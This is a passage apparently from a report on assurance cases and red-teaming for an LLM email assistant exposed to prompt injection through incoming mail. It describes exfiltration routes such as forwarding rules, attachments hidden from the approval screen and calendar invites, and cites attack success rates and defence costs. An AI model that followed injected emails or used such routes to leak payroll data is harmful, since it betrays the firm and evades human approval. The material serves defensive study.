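| Claim | An attacker who can only send email to the firm cannot make the assistant pass payroll data to an outsider, unless an employee knowingly approves it |
| Argument | Data can reach an outsider only through the sending tool or the display of replies. The tool holds every message to an outside address for approval. The display loads nothing from the web and has no clickable links. Both limits apply whatever the model writes |
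| Evidence | A review of the code; 2,000 direct calls to the sending tool with outside addresses in different formats, all held; network logs from 500 replies containing links and images, with no outside connection |
| Assumptions | There is no other route out; the list of inside addresses is correct; the approval screen shows the whole message; employees read it; the model provider keeps the data confidential; the firm runs the tested version with the tested settings |
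| What would defeat the claim | An inside address that forwards mail to an outsider; hidden text or an attachment that the approval screen leaves out; a new tool with its own connection; employees who approve without reading |

The claim doesn't cover false invoice totals, deleted emails or messages to colleagues. The maker needs other cases for those, or has to tell the firm that it makes no claim about them.

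### Using red teaming to attack the assumptions

The red team can test this claim by replacing the model with a program that makes the most harmful tool calls it can, then checking whether any payroll data gets out. The team doesn't need to find an email that fools the model. If none does get out, the result also covers emails nobody has thought of yet, as long as they could only lead to calls the program made.

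The testers then attack the assumptions. They look for an employee who forwards work email to a private account and try to hide a file from the approval screen. They add a calendar tool and see whether an invitation can carry payroll figures to an outside guest. Some assumptions are easier to check than a model's behaviour. For example, the firm's administrator can list every forwarding rule, while testers can try only some of the possible malicious invoices.

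The assumption about employees needs to be tested with people. Suppose the testers mix 40 messages containing payroll data into the ordinary ones waiting for approval, and employees approve six of the 40, or 15%. The claim then fails even though the code worked every time. If a malicious email fools the model 20% of the time, as in the maker's record, and employees approve 15% of the resulting messages, 3% of such emails get payroll data out. An attacker who sends ten has about a 26% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

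More warnings might make the problem worse. The maker would do better to block the assistant's access to payroll files when a request doesn't need them, which removes most of these messages before anyone has to judge them. The maker then has to revise the case and test again.

### Can an assurance case mislead?

The maker writes its own assurance case and wants its product to look safe, so it may choose a claim it can easily support and leave out unfavorable evidence. This has happened with safety cases for physical systems. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

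A maker can mislead people with either a written case or an attack success rate, but the written case at least gives critics specific statements to check. If the case for the email assistant left out forwarding rules, an outside tester could notice the gap by reading it, but would learn nothing about forwarding from a result of "0 successes in 300 tries".

This reply is convincing only if someone independent can see the full case, test the product, and publish or report their findings. The maker should also say in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim. Without these conditions, a case can be worse than a bare success rate because it looks more thorough.

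### What strict designs cost

Strict designs also make agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on tasks such as finding the sensors relevant to a fault in a cooling machine. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Sending instructions and data separately lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. Foerster and colleagues reported that the version for computer use retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

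But how much these restrictions reduce an application's usefulness depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the reduction to be small for most requests to an email assistant, because untrusted text seldom needs to decide which actions the assistant takes, though they did not measure this. Less restrictive checks can also have a small effect. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points.

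A strict design limits some requests more than others. If a user says "do all the tasks on my to-do list", the list determines the actions, so the agent can't plan without reading it. Ma and colleagues found that such requests were also the easiest to hijack. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of these cases on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything. A strict design therefore can't serve many of the requests that are most dangerous to allow.

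The maker of the email assistant can use a strict design for sending mail and a looser one for summaries that stay on the employee's screen. That should satisfy a catering firm that wants its invoices forwarded. A customer that wants the assistant to process its whole inbox unsupervised would have to give up that feature or accept a weaker assurance claim.
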